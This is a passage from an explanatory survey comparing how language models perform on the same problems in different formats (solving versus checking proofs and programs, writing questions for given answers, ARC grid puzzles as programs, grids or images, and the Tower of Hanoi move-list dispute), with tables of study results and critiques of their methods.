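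A pair can be inconsistent even when the model checks correctly. One of the puzzles starts from 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 and asks for a change to one number on the left that would make the total 52. (Changing the first 4 to 1 works.) Suppose a model changes the 19 to 7, which gives 61, and later labels 4 × 7 + 3 × 11 = 52 as false. The label is right, but the pair counts as inconsistent because the model rejected an answer it had given as correct. Because the score falls when a model checks better than it solves and rises when it makes the same mistake twice, it cannot be used as a transfer rate.

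*RankAlign* (2025) makes a different objection, that testing only the answer a model gives ignores how it would score other answers. It scores a range of candidate answers in two ways, by how probable each one is as the model's reply and by how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no" when asked whether it is right. Consistency is the correlation between the two scores. Even an ideal model would not have a perfect correlation because, as *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) points out, a good validator should accept both "heart attack" and a rarer name for the same thing, while a generator will naturally favour the common phrase.

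### The Generative AI Paradox

West, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models learn to produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need to produce it. Let *g* be performance at producing something for a task *t*, and *u* performance on a test of understanding it. The hypothesis is

*g*(human, *t*) = *g*(model, *t*) ⟹ *u*(human, *t*) − *u*(model, *t*) > *ε*,

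where *ε* is some reasonably large margin. In words, if a person and a model produce equally good work, the person will understand it noticeably better.

The hypothesis compares models with people and makes no claim about which format is harder for a model. Suppose a model writes an acceptable answer 80% of the time and picks the right one from a list 85% of the time, while people score 78% and 95%. These figures fit the hypothesis, yet the model is better at picking than at writing, and it could pick the right answer to every problem for which it can write an acceptable one.

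West and colleagues tested understanding in two ways. In the *selective* test, a model chooses the right response from several candidates, on the same kind of task for which it also writes responses. They ran this test with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions, and had crowd workers judge the written responses. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one of the models wrote better responses than people did but was worse than people at choosing the right one. Both models showed this pattern on 7 sets.

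In the *interrogative* test, a model answers questions about something it has written. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three people spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the story mentions only one design being sketched. The researchers kept only texts that people had accepted as correct, so the test comes close to measuring whether a model that can write a text can also understand it. Both models often answered incorrectly, and crowd workers answered the same questions more accurately.

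The human side of the comparison is weaker than the formula suggests. In the selective test, the datasets' reference answers stood in for human writing, and other people did the choosing. Nobody both wrote and chose, so the experiment cannot show how well a person who writes at GPT-4's level would choose. In the interrogative test, West and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that people can answer simple questions about their own writing almost perfectly, which is plausible for a short story.

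The gap between writing and choosing an answer also depends on how tempting the wrong answers are. When GPT-4 had to pick the right summary of a news article, it scored 100% when the alternatives were about unrelated topics and 19% when they were subtly wrong. People stayed accurate with both. That contrast supports the hypothesis, but it also means that a tester can produce almost any gap by adjusting the wrong answers.

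The image experiments used Midjourney to make pictures and separate systems, such as CLIP, to judge them, so they do not show whether a system can judge its own work.

In a smaller study, *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that four models were worse at evaluating answers to trivia questions than at answering the questions. The models also sometimes correctly evaluated answers to questions they could not answer. *The Future of Facts* (2026), however, finds that models are better at checking facts than recalling them. It argues that this is compatible with the paradox because West and colleagues studied a different class of task, where the causes may differ.

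### Solving and checking the same problems

Neither line of work reports which individual problems a model could both solve and check, but Zhang and colleagues, whose examples of good days and tangents appeared earlier, do. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each attempted 800 problems, half from GSM8K (school word problems) and half from MATH (competition problems), and looked for the first wrong step in a written solution to each one. The following shares of problems are averages over three runs.

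| Problems | Model | Solved and checked | Solved only | Checked only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | 46.1% | 48.8% | 0.3% | 4.8% |
| GSM8K | GPT-5 | 48.9% | 48.5% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| MATH | GPT-4 | 18.3% | 11.5% | 16.1% | 54.1% |
| MATH | GPT-5 | 21.5% | 9.0% | 17.1% | 52.4% |

On GSM8K, the models had solved almost all the problems they checked correctly, so checking looks like the harder format. On MATH, there were many problems that they solved but failed to check correctly, and many where the reverse happened. In all four rows, checking was 34 to 46 percentage points more accurate on problems the models had solved than on those they hadn't. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that skill in solving supports skill in checking.

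Most of the successful checks in the table were approvals, so the table is less informative than it looks. The published accuracies imply that about 48% of the GSM8K solutions and 39% of the MATH solutions contained no error, and a checker that approved everything would have achieved those scores. GPT-4 scored 46.4% and 34.5%, and GPT-5 scored 49.3% and 38.6%, so neither did meaningfully better than that. Because easy problems are also more likely to come with error-free solutions, a lenient checker would do better on the problems it can solve even if solving them didn't help it check.

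There are signs of faulty marking too. The models located the first error in only 5% to 10% of the flawed solutions. GPT-4's step number in the tangent problem was one too high. If it often counted steps from one while the answer key counts from zero, that alone could produce such a low figure. GPT-5's solve rate on MATH is also suspiciously low. It was 30.5%, less than a percentage point above GPT-4's, while GPT-5 solved 97.4% of GSM8K. The marking may have rejected correct answers written in a different form, in which case the models also solved many of the "checked only" items.

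*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers better evidence that checking can be easier than solving. Three models wrote solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems and then judged their own solutions step by step. For each solution, the study compares the share of steps that human annotators considered correct (the solve rate) with the share on which the model's verdict matched the annotators' (the verification rate). For all three models, the verification rate was higher on all but a few problems.

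Blanket approval has a simple effect on this comparison. Let *s* be the share of correct steps, *t* the share of correct steps that the model accepts, and *f* the share of wrong steps that it rejects. The verification rate is *st* + (1 − *s*)*f*, which exceeds *s* only if

(1 − *s*)*f* > *s*(1 − *t*).

A model that approves every step has *t* = 1 and *f* = 0, so its verification rate equals its solve rate. A verification rate above the solve rate means the model rejected more wrong steps than correct ones. The three models could therefore find some of their own mistakes on a second look. Judging single steps is still easier than judging a whole solution, where missing one error is enough to make the verdict wrong.

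### Proofs at doctoral level

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines whole proofs. Part of the study uses 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Eleven model configurations tried to prove each result and also judged 91 model-written proofs of the same results. Mathematicians had already assessed these proofs, and a correct verdict counted only if the model's reasons agreed with theirs. The results for six of the configurations were as follows:

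| Model | Problems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 62.1% | 53.3% | 63.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8% | 96.5% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7% | 68.5% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 99.5% | 41.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.7% | 95.9% | 32.5% |

Across all eleven models, better provers tended to reject more invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78) but accept fewer valid ones (−0.49). These tendencies largely cancel, so proving skill correlated only weakly (0.21) with a combined checking score. The exceptions are large; for example, Opus 4.8 proved far more of the results than GLM-5.2 but also accepted more of the invalid proofs.

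GPT-5.5's low acceptance rate comes mostly from strict marking, not from misunderstanding the mathematics. On the full collection of 888 proofs, it wrongly rejected 95 valid ones, and in 94 of those cases it was too strict, for instance treating a conventional omission as a serious gap. Someone who wanted publishable proofs might prefer that standard. When solving a problem, a model can meet the marker's standard by writing more than necessary, but when checking a proof, it has to guess what that standard is.

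The score also fell considerably when the explanations were marked as well as the verdicts. On the full collection, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but gave an acceptable explanation as well for only 55.1%. So for nearly a fifth of the invalid proofs, it gave the right verdict without correctly identifying what was wrong.

Kong and colleagues argue that avoiding a type of error is different from being able to spot it. Only 2 of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs had structural errors, such as an incomplete argument, but as a checker it accepted 25 proofs by others that had such errors. This is some evidence for their claim, though the second number depends on how many such errors the collection contained. A model that habitually writes arguments out in full can avoid gaps without looking for them.

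The success rates for proving and checking are not directly comparable. To build the collection, the researchers had a model judge each proof several times and kept those on which its verdicts varied, which favours proofs that are hard to judge. An automatic verifier marked the models' own proofs, and on a held-out sample of difficult cases it accepted 79% of valid proofs and 15% of invalid ones. The averages for each model also do not show whether GPT-5.5 caught errors mainly in proofs of results it could prove itself.

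Training results give some further evidence that solving and checking are partly separate skills. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to solve problems improved only slightly at judging other models' solutions, and some became noticeably worse.

### Breaking a wrong program

The disagreement over standards doesn't arise with programs, because a computer can run them. In REFUTE, the test by Sinha and colleagues described earlier, a model is given a faulty contest program and writes code that produces an input for it. The model succeeds if the input obeys the problem's limits and makes the faulty program give a different output from a correct one. The model o3-mini succeeded on fewer than 9% of the faulty programs, although its rating implied that it could solve nearly half of the problems.

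If o3-mini had solved that many of these problems, it would have solved but failed to refute at least 39% of them. Since the solve rate is only an estimate, the result is a gap between two rates. Calling it a nesting violation would also require showing that refuting is the easier format.

The selection of programs made refuting harder. Sinha and colleagues chose subtly wrong programs that human experts had broken. They also wanted failing inputs that a model could not look up, which favored programs that fail on larger inputs, because the contest site does not publish those in full. Programs with obvious mistakes usually fail on a small input, so the selection tended to exclude them. The 9% is therefore a success rate on well-hidden bugs, and o3-mini would probably do better on a random sample of wrong programs.

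Which programs the models refuted also depended on the method. When the researchers told models to search with partly random inputs, most refuted fewer programs overall, but the models refuted another 6% of the programs that had survived the earlier methods. That is a large addition compared with the best single result, which is under 9%, although some of it may be random variation between runs.

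Newer models do much better on a similar test. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had models attack contest programs that passed a weaker set of tests but failed the official one. The models could run the target program and had up to five rounds to refine an attack. The table compares their success with how often they solved contest problems under the study's stricter tests.

| Model | Programs broken | Problems solved |
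|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.8% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 51.4% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 35.7% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning off | 23.8% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 10.0% | 47.5% |

These figures do not show how the same models would do on REFUTE, since the programs and the set-up differ. The extra tools probably explain only part of the improvement, because o3-mini also had feedback from running code, and removing any single component of the newer system lowered GPT-5-Mini's score by less than 5 percentage points.

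GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 3.0 Flash solved almost the same share of problems, but GPT-5-Mini broke nearly 50% more programs. A model's solve rate is therefore a poor guide to how well it will refute. Refuting also relied more on extended reasoning than solving did. With reasoning turned off, DeepSeek V3.2 solved about a quarter fewer problems and made nearly two thirds fewer successful attacks.

### Writing a question to fit an answer

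*Reverse Question Answering* (Balepur, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested the fourth print-shop format, writing a problem with a given answer. The answers in its 3,443 question-and-answer pairs were plain numbers, numbers attached to a fact (such as a date), well-known names or obscure names. Sixteen models answered the questions. Separately, each model saw only the answer and had to write a question to which that was the correct answer.

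Asked to write a problem whose answer was 488, GPT-4 wrote one asking for the sum of the first eight prime numbers. When the researchers gave it that problem, it correctly answered 77, so it could solve the problem but had failed to write one that matched the given answer.

Three yes/no judgements locate the failure in a case like this.

| Does the given answer fit the question? | Does the model's later answer fit it? | Do the two answers match? | What failed |
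|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | No | Writing |
| Yes | No | No | Answering |
| No | No | No | Both |

These four patterns covered 91% of cases. The others came from marking errors or faulty questions, such as an ambiguous question with two different answers that both fit.

In the 488 example, only the writing failed. The same happened when Claude Opus had to write a question with the answer "127 countries". It asked how many members of the United Nations have no veto in the Security Council, and later answered its own question correctly with 188. Opus correctly answered 33% of its own invalid questions, so missing knowledge cannot account for all of them. Comparing its new answer with the one it had been given would have caught that 33%.

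For numbers, the models were much better at answering questions than at writing them, with accuracy gaps above 80 percentage points for some Command-R and Llama 3 models. For names, they were slightly more accurate at writing than answering in 31 of 32 comparisons (16 models, each tested on well-known and obscure names). A model marked the written questions, and its marks matched people's only 90% of the time, which could distort differences this small. But a hand-marked sample of 1,280 items showed the same pattern.

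Balepur and colleagues conclude that models are not consistently better at generation or at validation. They count writing a question as generation and answering it as validation, whereas West and colleagues count a free-text answer as generation. The reversal is good evidence against a general rule that models produce better than they comprehend, or vice versa. It has less bearing on whether a model can check a finished solution, because no model in this experiment had to judge one.

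Much of the reversal probably comes from who chooses the question. The direct questions about plain numbers were one-step calculations such as 26 × 4, which are easy for these models. A model asked to write a question for 488 could have kept its task just as easy by asking "What is 400 + 88?" In a sample of questions from three strong models, the valid ones were often single calculations or familiar facts, such as the number of days in a leap year, while the failures often combined several steps. Balepur and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences has taught models to favour complicated output. When the answer is a name, the freedom to choose the question helps, because a model writing about van Gogh can ask about his most famous painting, while a model answering a trivia question must use the clue it is given.

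A model can also write a problem that it fails to solve. In *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a model takes an existing programming contest problem, changes some of its conditions, and writes both a fast solution and a slow but simple one. The system keeps the new problem only if the two programs agree on every test the slow one can finish in time. This filter raised the share of correct fast solutions from 86% to 94%.

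About 4.2% of the problems were sound and solvable by other models or people, but not by the model that wrote them. This may be because the model started from an existing problem, and a small change to the conditions can make a problem much harder even if the writer does not foresee how. Some of these cases could also be bad luck, since a model can fail a few times on a problem it sometimes solves. On around 5% of the generated problems, the model succeeded in between 10% and 50% of its attempts.

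Models were much less reliable at recognising which of the problems were good. Expert problem-setters' quality ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with one another, but only 0.07 with those of OpenAI's o3.

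## Do stating a rule, writing a program and giving the final output solve the same items?

A model could answer the print-shop question by giving the finishing time (11:20), stating the rule (add up the lengths of the jobs, then add ten minutes for each gap between them), or writing a program that calculates the finishing time for any list of jobs. In experiments with grid puzzles, models that succeed in one of these formats often fail in another on the same puzzle, even though anyone who knows the rule should be able to apply it and a correct program only has to be run.

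The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which the second grid is a transformed version of the first. The solver must work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colours, and models normally receive them as rows of digits. An answer is correct only if every cell is correct. Every puzzle follows a different logic, so nobody can prepare for a particular one, and the solver gets two attempts (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC Prize 2024*).

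### Writing a program or filling in the grid

In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained two copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same artificial puzzles. One copy learned to write a Python program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, which the paper calls *induction*. The other learned to output the final grid directly, which it calls *transduction*.

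At test time, the first copy wrote 2,048 programs for each puzzle. The system discarded those that failed on the example pairs and took its answers from the rest. The second copy output the grids to which it assigned the highest probability. A combined system used a program's answer if any program fitted the examples, and the direct answer otherwise. The table shows the share of 400 ARC puzzles that each solved. Two language models helped make the training puzzles. The last row comes from a scaled-up version with more training data, more programs per puzzle and, for the copy that outputs grids, extra training on each test puzzle's examples.

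| Training puzzles | Program | Direct grid | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions and code by GPT-4o-mini | 11.07% | 13.50% | 19.50% |
| Descriptions by GPT-4, code by GPT-4o-mini | 18.78% | 15.25% | 26.50% |
| Scaled-up version | 38.00% | 43.00% | 56.75% |

The combined system can only solve a puzzle that at least one of the two copies solves, so its score limits how many puzzles both copies can have solved. In the second row, that limit is 18.78 + 15.25 − 26.50 = 7.53% of the puzzles. The transfer rate is therefore at most 40% from program to grid and at most 49% from grid to program, which means each copy failed more than half of the puzzles the other solved. Loevinger's H is below 0.38 in all three rows, well under the median of 0.74 between two runs of the same format in the programming study.

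To check whether chance explained the split, Li and colleagues trained many models of each kind from different random starting points. The puzzles a model solved correlated strongly with those solved by other models of its own kind, but not with those solved by models of the other kind. Retraining is a stronger control than rerunning a finished model because it also accounts for random variation in training.

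However, the experiment compares two specialist models, not one model answering in two formats. Another difference is that a system can test a program on the example pairs before using it, but has no such test for a grid. About 9% of the programs that passed this test still gave a wrong answer for the new grid.

Programs did better on puzzles that needed exact calculation or combined several ideas, while direct answers did better on looser visual judgements. On ConceptARC, a simpler collection in which each puzzle isolates one idea, programs did better in groups such as counting, and direct answers did better in judging whether a shape was more horizontal or more vertical. This split is understandable, because counting takes one line of Python, but separating horizontal shapes from vertical ones requires an exact definition, and the obvious definitions fail on some shapes.

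Neither format was consistently harder. Direct answers solved more puzzles after training on the cheaper puzzles, and programs solved more after training on the better ones. In a scaled-down version that wrote only a few hundred programs per puzzle, programs solved 14% of the puzzles and direct answers solved 32%. Li and colleagues point out that, in theory, the two kinds of model should converge with unlimited training data, since both learn the same mapping from examples to answers.

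### Do newer systems still show the split?

ARC competitors noticed the pattern before anyone studied it closely. According to Chollet and colleagues, it became apparent in late 2023, as soon as direct answers began to score above zero. By the end of 2024, all the top entries combined writing programs with answering directly, while the best entries that used only one approach scored around 40%.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) provides the most detailed later evidence. It describes a solver for ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC. The solver used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and made up to 29 attempts at each test grid: 8 from the puzzle as text, 10 from an image and 11 by writing code. It stopped early when the first attempts agreed, but made all 29 on 130 test grids.

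We can reconstruct the solved sets for those 130 grids from the published overlaps. At least one code attempt was right on 95 of them, at least one image attempt on 88 and at least one text attempt on 84. All three formats succeeded on 66. Text succeeded on 7 grids where every code attempt failed, and code succeeded on 18 where every text attempt failed, which gives an H of 0.69. These solved sets are much closer to nested than the specialists' were. One likely reason is that GPT-5.2 reasons at length before it answers in text and may work out the rule on the way, so its text answers are no longer direct in the older sense.

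Chance could explain these totals. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a certain puzzle on any attempt in any format. At least one of 11 code attempts will then succeed 69% of the time, and the other 18 attempts will all fail 15% of the time, so the puzzle will look solvable only by code in about one case in ten. Only seven of the 130 grids showed that pattern.

Single puzzles give better evidence. On one test grid, 7 of the 11 code attempts were right, but none of the 18 attempts in other formats were. If format made no difference, all seven successes would be code attempts about once in 5,000 times. On another grid, 7 of the 10 image attempts succeeded, along with 1 of the 8 text attempts and none of the code attempts. GPT-5.2 made most of the attempts in every format, so differences between models probably don't explain these results. Land picked these as clear examples out of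 130, but even so, two results this uneven would rarely occur by chance. He suggests that the first puzzle involves tracing a boundary, which is easy to program, and that the second magnifies a small region like a lens, which is easier to spot in a picture.

### The same puzzles as digits and as images

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models all 480 ConceptARC items, once as digits and once as images. Each reply had to contain the final grid and a rule stated in words instead of as a program. In some runs the models could also write and run Python code. The table gives the share of grids that were exactly right on a single attempt, with a medium amount of reasoning.

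| | Digits | Images | Digits, with Python | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 75.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 55.0% | 6.9% |

People saw the puzzles as images, filled in the grids with an editing tool, and got 73.0% right. o3 did slightly better than people when it was given the puzzles as digits, and far worse when it was given images.

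Claude Sonnet 4's score of 60.2% is partly an artefact of marking, because the model often wrote its grids with brackets or commas that the marking program didn't accept. Counting those grids as correct would raise its score to 72.5%, while the scores of o3 and Gemini would not change.

When puzzles were given as images instead of digits, o3 lost less accuracy in stating rules than in producing grids. Without Python, its share of correct grids fell from 77.1% to 5.6%, while the share of items for which it stated the rule the puzzle's designers intended fell from 55% to about 30%, according to the published breakdown. It therefore described the transformation correctly but got the grid wrong on roughly 130 of the 480 image items. Misreading the image explains much of this. Even with Python, about half of o3's replies to images contained a visible misreading, such as the wrong grid size or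 an object slightly out of place.

Changing only the symbols can also lower accuracy. Beger and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on the original ARC puzzles, first with the usual ten digits and then with punctuation marks and other symbols in their place. The digits stand for colours, so the change should make no difference. Accuracy was 77% and 81% in two runs with digits, but 63% and 67% in two runs with symbols. This gap of about 14 points is well above the 4-point difference between runs of the same version. Beger and colleagues conclude that the model has adapted too closely to the standard digits, which appear in nearly all published ARC tests.

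### Right grids from unintended rules

In one ConceptARC puzzle, the rule shown by the examples is to remove the top and bottom objects from a stack. Claude stated this rule correctly. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number and remove the first two. This rule fits all the examples only because of the arbitrary numbers that stand for the colours, and it gave a wrong answer on the new grid. o3 proposed removing the smallest objects, which doesn't fit the examples at all.

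Beger and colleagues sorted every rule from the runs with Python into these three kinds, which they called intended, unintended and incorrect. The following table shows their percentages converted into counts out of 480. "Grid only" means a right grid without the intended rule, and "rule only" means the intended rule without a right grid.

| Model and version | Both | Grid only | Rule only | Neither |
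|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, digits | 264 | 99 | 11 | 106 |
| o3, images | 98 | 42 | 94 | 246 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, digits | 210 | 80 | 11 | 179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 22 | 6 | 91 | 361 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, digits | 212 | 52 | 64 | 152 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 19 | 14 | 50 | 397 |

When the puzzles used digits, o3 and Gemini gave the right grid for almost all the items on which they stated the intended rule. For o3 the share was 96%, but 27% of its right grids came without that rule. With images, o3 gave the right grid for only half of the items on which it stated the intended rule. Stating the rule was therefore harder for o3 than producing the grid when the puzzles used digits, but easier when they used images.

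The order also depends on what counts as a correct rule. If any rule that fits the examples counts, o3's total with digits rises from 275 rules to about 412, which is more than its 363 correct grids. There is still a good case for accepting only intended rules, because 61 of o3's 117 wrong grids with digits came with an unintended rule that fitted every example but usually failed on the new grid.

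Beger and colleagues interpret these results as a gap between performance and competence, in which scores on digits overstate the models' competence and scores on images understate it. Their comparison with people supports this only in part. About 7% of people's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, but another 19% came with a rule that was missing or too unclear to judge. People also never saw the colour numbers, so they could not have used them as Gemini did. On images, 30% of o3's correct grids still came without the intended rule, although with Python o3 could turn the picture back into numbers.

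The totals are more reliable than the label on any single item. Two judges agreed on a rule's category about 85% of the time. When the models repeated 48 of the digit items three times without Python, their rules were in the same category in all three runs for only 54% to 56% of items. On the grids, o3's results were steadier, with a one-way rerun loss of about 6%, but Claude's loss was 16%.

The size of the answer also seems to matter, because a model that has found the right rule can still make a mistake while writing out a long answer. On counting puzzles, where the answer is often a single short row, o3 with digits and Python scored 80% and people scored 61%. On puzzles that involve deleting stray cells and copying out the rest of the grid, o3 scored 47% and people scored 89%.

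### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about long answers concerns the Tower of Hanoi. The solver has to move a stack of discs of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The method for ten discs is to move the top nine to the spare peg, then the largest to its destination, then the nine on top of it, using the same method for the nine. A program of about a dozen lines can do this for any number of discs. But the list of moves roughly doubles with each extra disc, since *n* discs need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten.

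Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, asked reasoning models for the complete list of moves that solves the Tower of Hanoi. Each model made about 25 attempts at each number of discs, and a simulator failed any list that contained an illegal move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five discs, but with about eight or more, its accuracy collapsed to near zero. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini collapsed too. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write less reasoning, although their output limit allowed more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise.

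A model's accuracy on complete lists of moves can collapse even if its accuracy on each move stays high. If it gets each move right with probability *p*, independently, it gets the whole list right with probability *p* raised to the number of moves. The shortest solution to a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi has 1,023 moves, so a model with 99.9% accuracy per move would get the whole list right with probability 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%.

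| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disc roughly squares the success rate. A model that succeeds 80% of the time with some number of discs would succeed about 64% of the time with one more disc, 41% with two more, 17% with three more and 3% with four more.

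DeepSeek-R1's collapse fits this pattern. It solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles and none with nine discs. The eight-disc result implies an accuracy of 99.3% per move, and at that accuracy only about 3% of nine-disc move lists would be perfect. A model that accurate would have a more than 40% chance of producing no perfect list in 25 attempts.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results do not fit a constant error rate per move. If "almost perfect" with five discs means 95%, the same accuracy per move would produce a perfect eight-disc list about two thirds of the time, but the model almost never produced one. With eight discs, the models typically made their first mistake around move 40 or 50, which suggests an error rate of about 2% per move, far higher than with five discs. So accuracy per move seems to fall as the puzzle grows, and the greater number of moves explains only part of the failure.

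Shojaee and colleagues reject the idea that random choices over a long answer caused the collapse, because DeepSeek-R1 also failed at temperature zero. But a model at temperature zero still makes a mistake whenever its most likely next move is wrong, and these mistakes also accumulate over a long answer.

### Did the models run out of room?

Critics argued that the models failed because their answers were too long for the output limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested this by having models list whole solutions within a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no reply was cut off.

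Shojaee and colleagues allowed 64,000 tokens. If a move takes about ten tokens, the complete list of moves takes fewer than 3,000 tokens for eight discs and about 10,000 for ten. With ten discs, the models typically made their first mistake around move 100, long before they reached the limit. The objection is stronger for twelve discs, where the list would take about 41,000 tokens. Under the prompt's instructions, the models had to include the complete list whenever they tried out a solution in their reasoning, so one trial and the final answer would together exceed the limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed puzzles with more than twelve discs from their results.

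### Giving the model the method

If models fail because they can't find the method, giving it to them should help. Shojaee and colleagues put the recursive procedure for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, and the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of discs. This suggests that the models mainly had trouble carrying out the method.

They repeated the test with a puzzle about swapping red and blue checkers, and again giving the model the procedure didn't help. This is weaker evidence because the procedure was a trial-and-error search that backs up whenever it gets stuck. A model following it by hand might have to examine many more positions than the solution contains, so having the procedure did not reduce the task to copying out moves.

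Asking a model to write a program for the Tower of Hanoi would test whether it knows the method without making it list every move. Shojaee and colleagues deliberately ruled this out, arguing that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. A correct program would therefore be little evidence of reasoning, just as an integral solved by software is little evidence of a student's ability in a maths exam. This is a fair objection to using the program as the only test, but listing every move has the opposite weakness, since a model that fully understands the method can fail after one slip in a thousand moves.

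River Crossing, another of their puzzles, better supports the original claim. Actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. With three pairs, the solution takes only 11 moves, so a model with 99.9% accuracy per move would complete it 99% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed, typically after about four moves, and the length of the answer cannot explain this. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that its training data contained few examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles.

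### Splitting the list into steps

Later experiments separate knowing the method from writing a long list. A prompt in *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supplies a method for the ten-disc puzzle and asks for only the first 30 moves. The method writes each move's number in binary and uses the position of the last 1 to find which disc to move. Move 12 is 1100, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. The prompt also shuffles the discs' labels, which makes it harder for a model to recite a familiar list. A model with 99.9% accuracy per move would get all 30 moves right about 97% of the time, so frequent failure would suggest trouble with the method itself.

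*LEAD* (2026) goes further and splits the puzzle into single steps. Its prompt gives the model a position from partway through the game and tells it that it doesn't need to solve the whole puzzle. Each step can then be requested several times and the majority answer used. If a model is right on 99.9% of steps and its mistakes are independent, at least two of three answers will be wrong only about three times in a million. The chance of getting all 1,023 moves right would rise from 36% to 99.7%, with three times as many requests. The gain depends on independent mistakes because voting can't correct a mistake the model makes every time it sees the same position.

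## What causes solved sets to differ, and can training bring them together?

Splitting the Tower of Hanoi into single moves tests whether the length of the answer caused a model's failure. Other possible causes need separate comparisons.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Extra demands, such as a long answer or an image to read | The same problem and information with a lighter demand | Shorten the output, or give the image as text |
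| Cues in the format | The same question with the cue hidden until the model has reasoned | Delay or remove the cue |
| A different computation or search | The same problem with the search already done | Supply a tool, or point to the suspect step |
| Not noticing that known material applies | The same task with and without a sentence naming the problem | Name the problem |
| Uneven exposure to formats in training | Copies of one model trained on the same facts in different formats | Train on the missing format |
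| Items near the edge of ability | Repeated runs in a single format | Average over several runs |

Some of these interventions have large effects. Python greatly improved o3's results on image puzzles, and a reminder of what a character knew greatly improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's predictions of behaviour. But an improvement alone doesn't identify the cause, since extra reasoning time, for example, might raise scores in every format. A change isolates a cause only if it helps the failing format more than the format in which the model already did well.

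To test the effect of a cue, the tester does the opposite and takes something away. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) describes one such design for science problems. Ten worked examples, each pairing some observations with a numerical answer, may lead a model to fit a pattern to the numbers instead of recalling the scientific law. In the test condition, the model has to state the law before it sees the examples. If its accuracy recovers, the examples were interfering with its recall of a law it had already learned.

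Psychologists have tested hints similar to naming the problem. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, describes experiments in which people read a military story and then tried to solve a medical problem with a parallel solution. Few made the connection unprompted, but in one experiment everyone solved the problem when told to use the story as a hint.

*CORE* (2025) reports that when models failed a mathematics exercise, they could usually still describe the relevant concept correctly. Repeating the exercise with the concept named in the prompt would help show whether the models had overlooked the concept or misapplied it.

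### A ladder of hints

When a task has several steps, a tester can look for the step where a model fails by adding hints one at a time. Suppose a model answers the print-shop email by telling the customer that a courier at 11:15 is fine. The tester runs the task 20 times with no hint, then 20 more times after adding each hint, keeping the earlier ones and starting a new conversation for every run. The results might look like this.

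| Rung | Hint added | Good replies out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 2 |
| 1 | "Check that the jobs will be ready when the courier comes." | 4 |
| 2 | "The press needs cleaning between jobs. See the manual." | 15 |
| 3 | The job lengths and the cleaning time | 16 |
| 4 | "Add the job lengths, plus one cleaning for each gap." | 16 |
| 5 | "The last job finishes at 11:20." | 20 |

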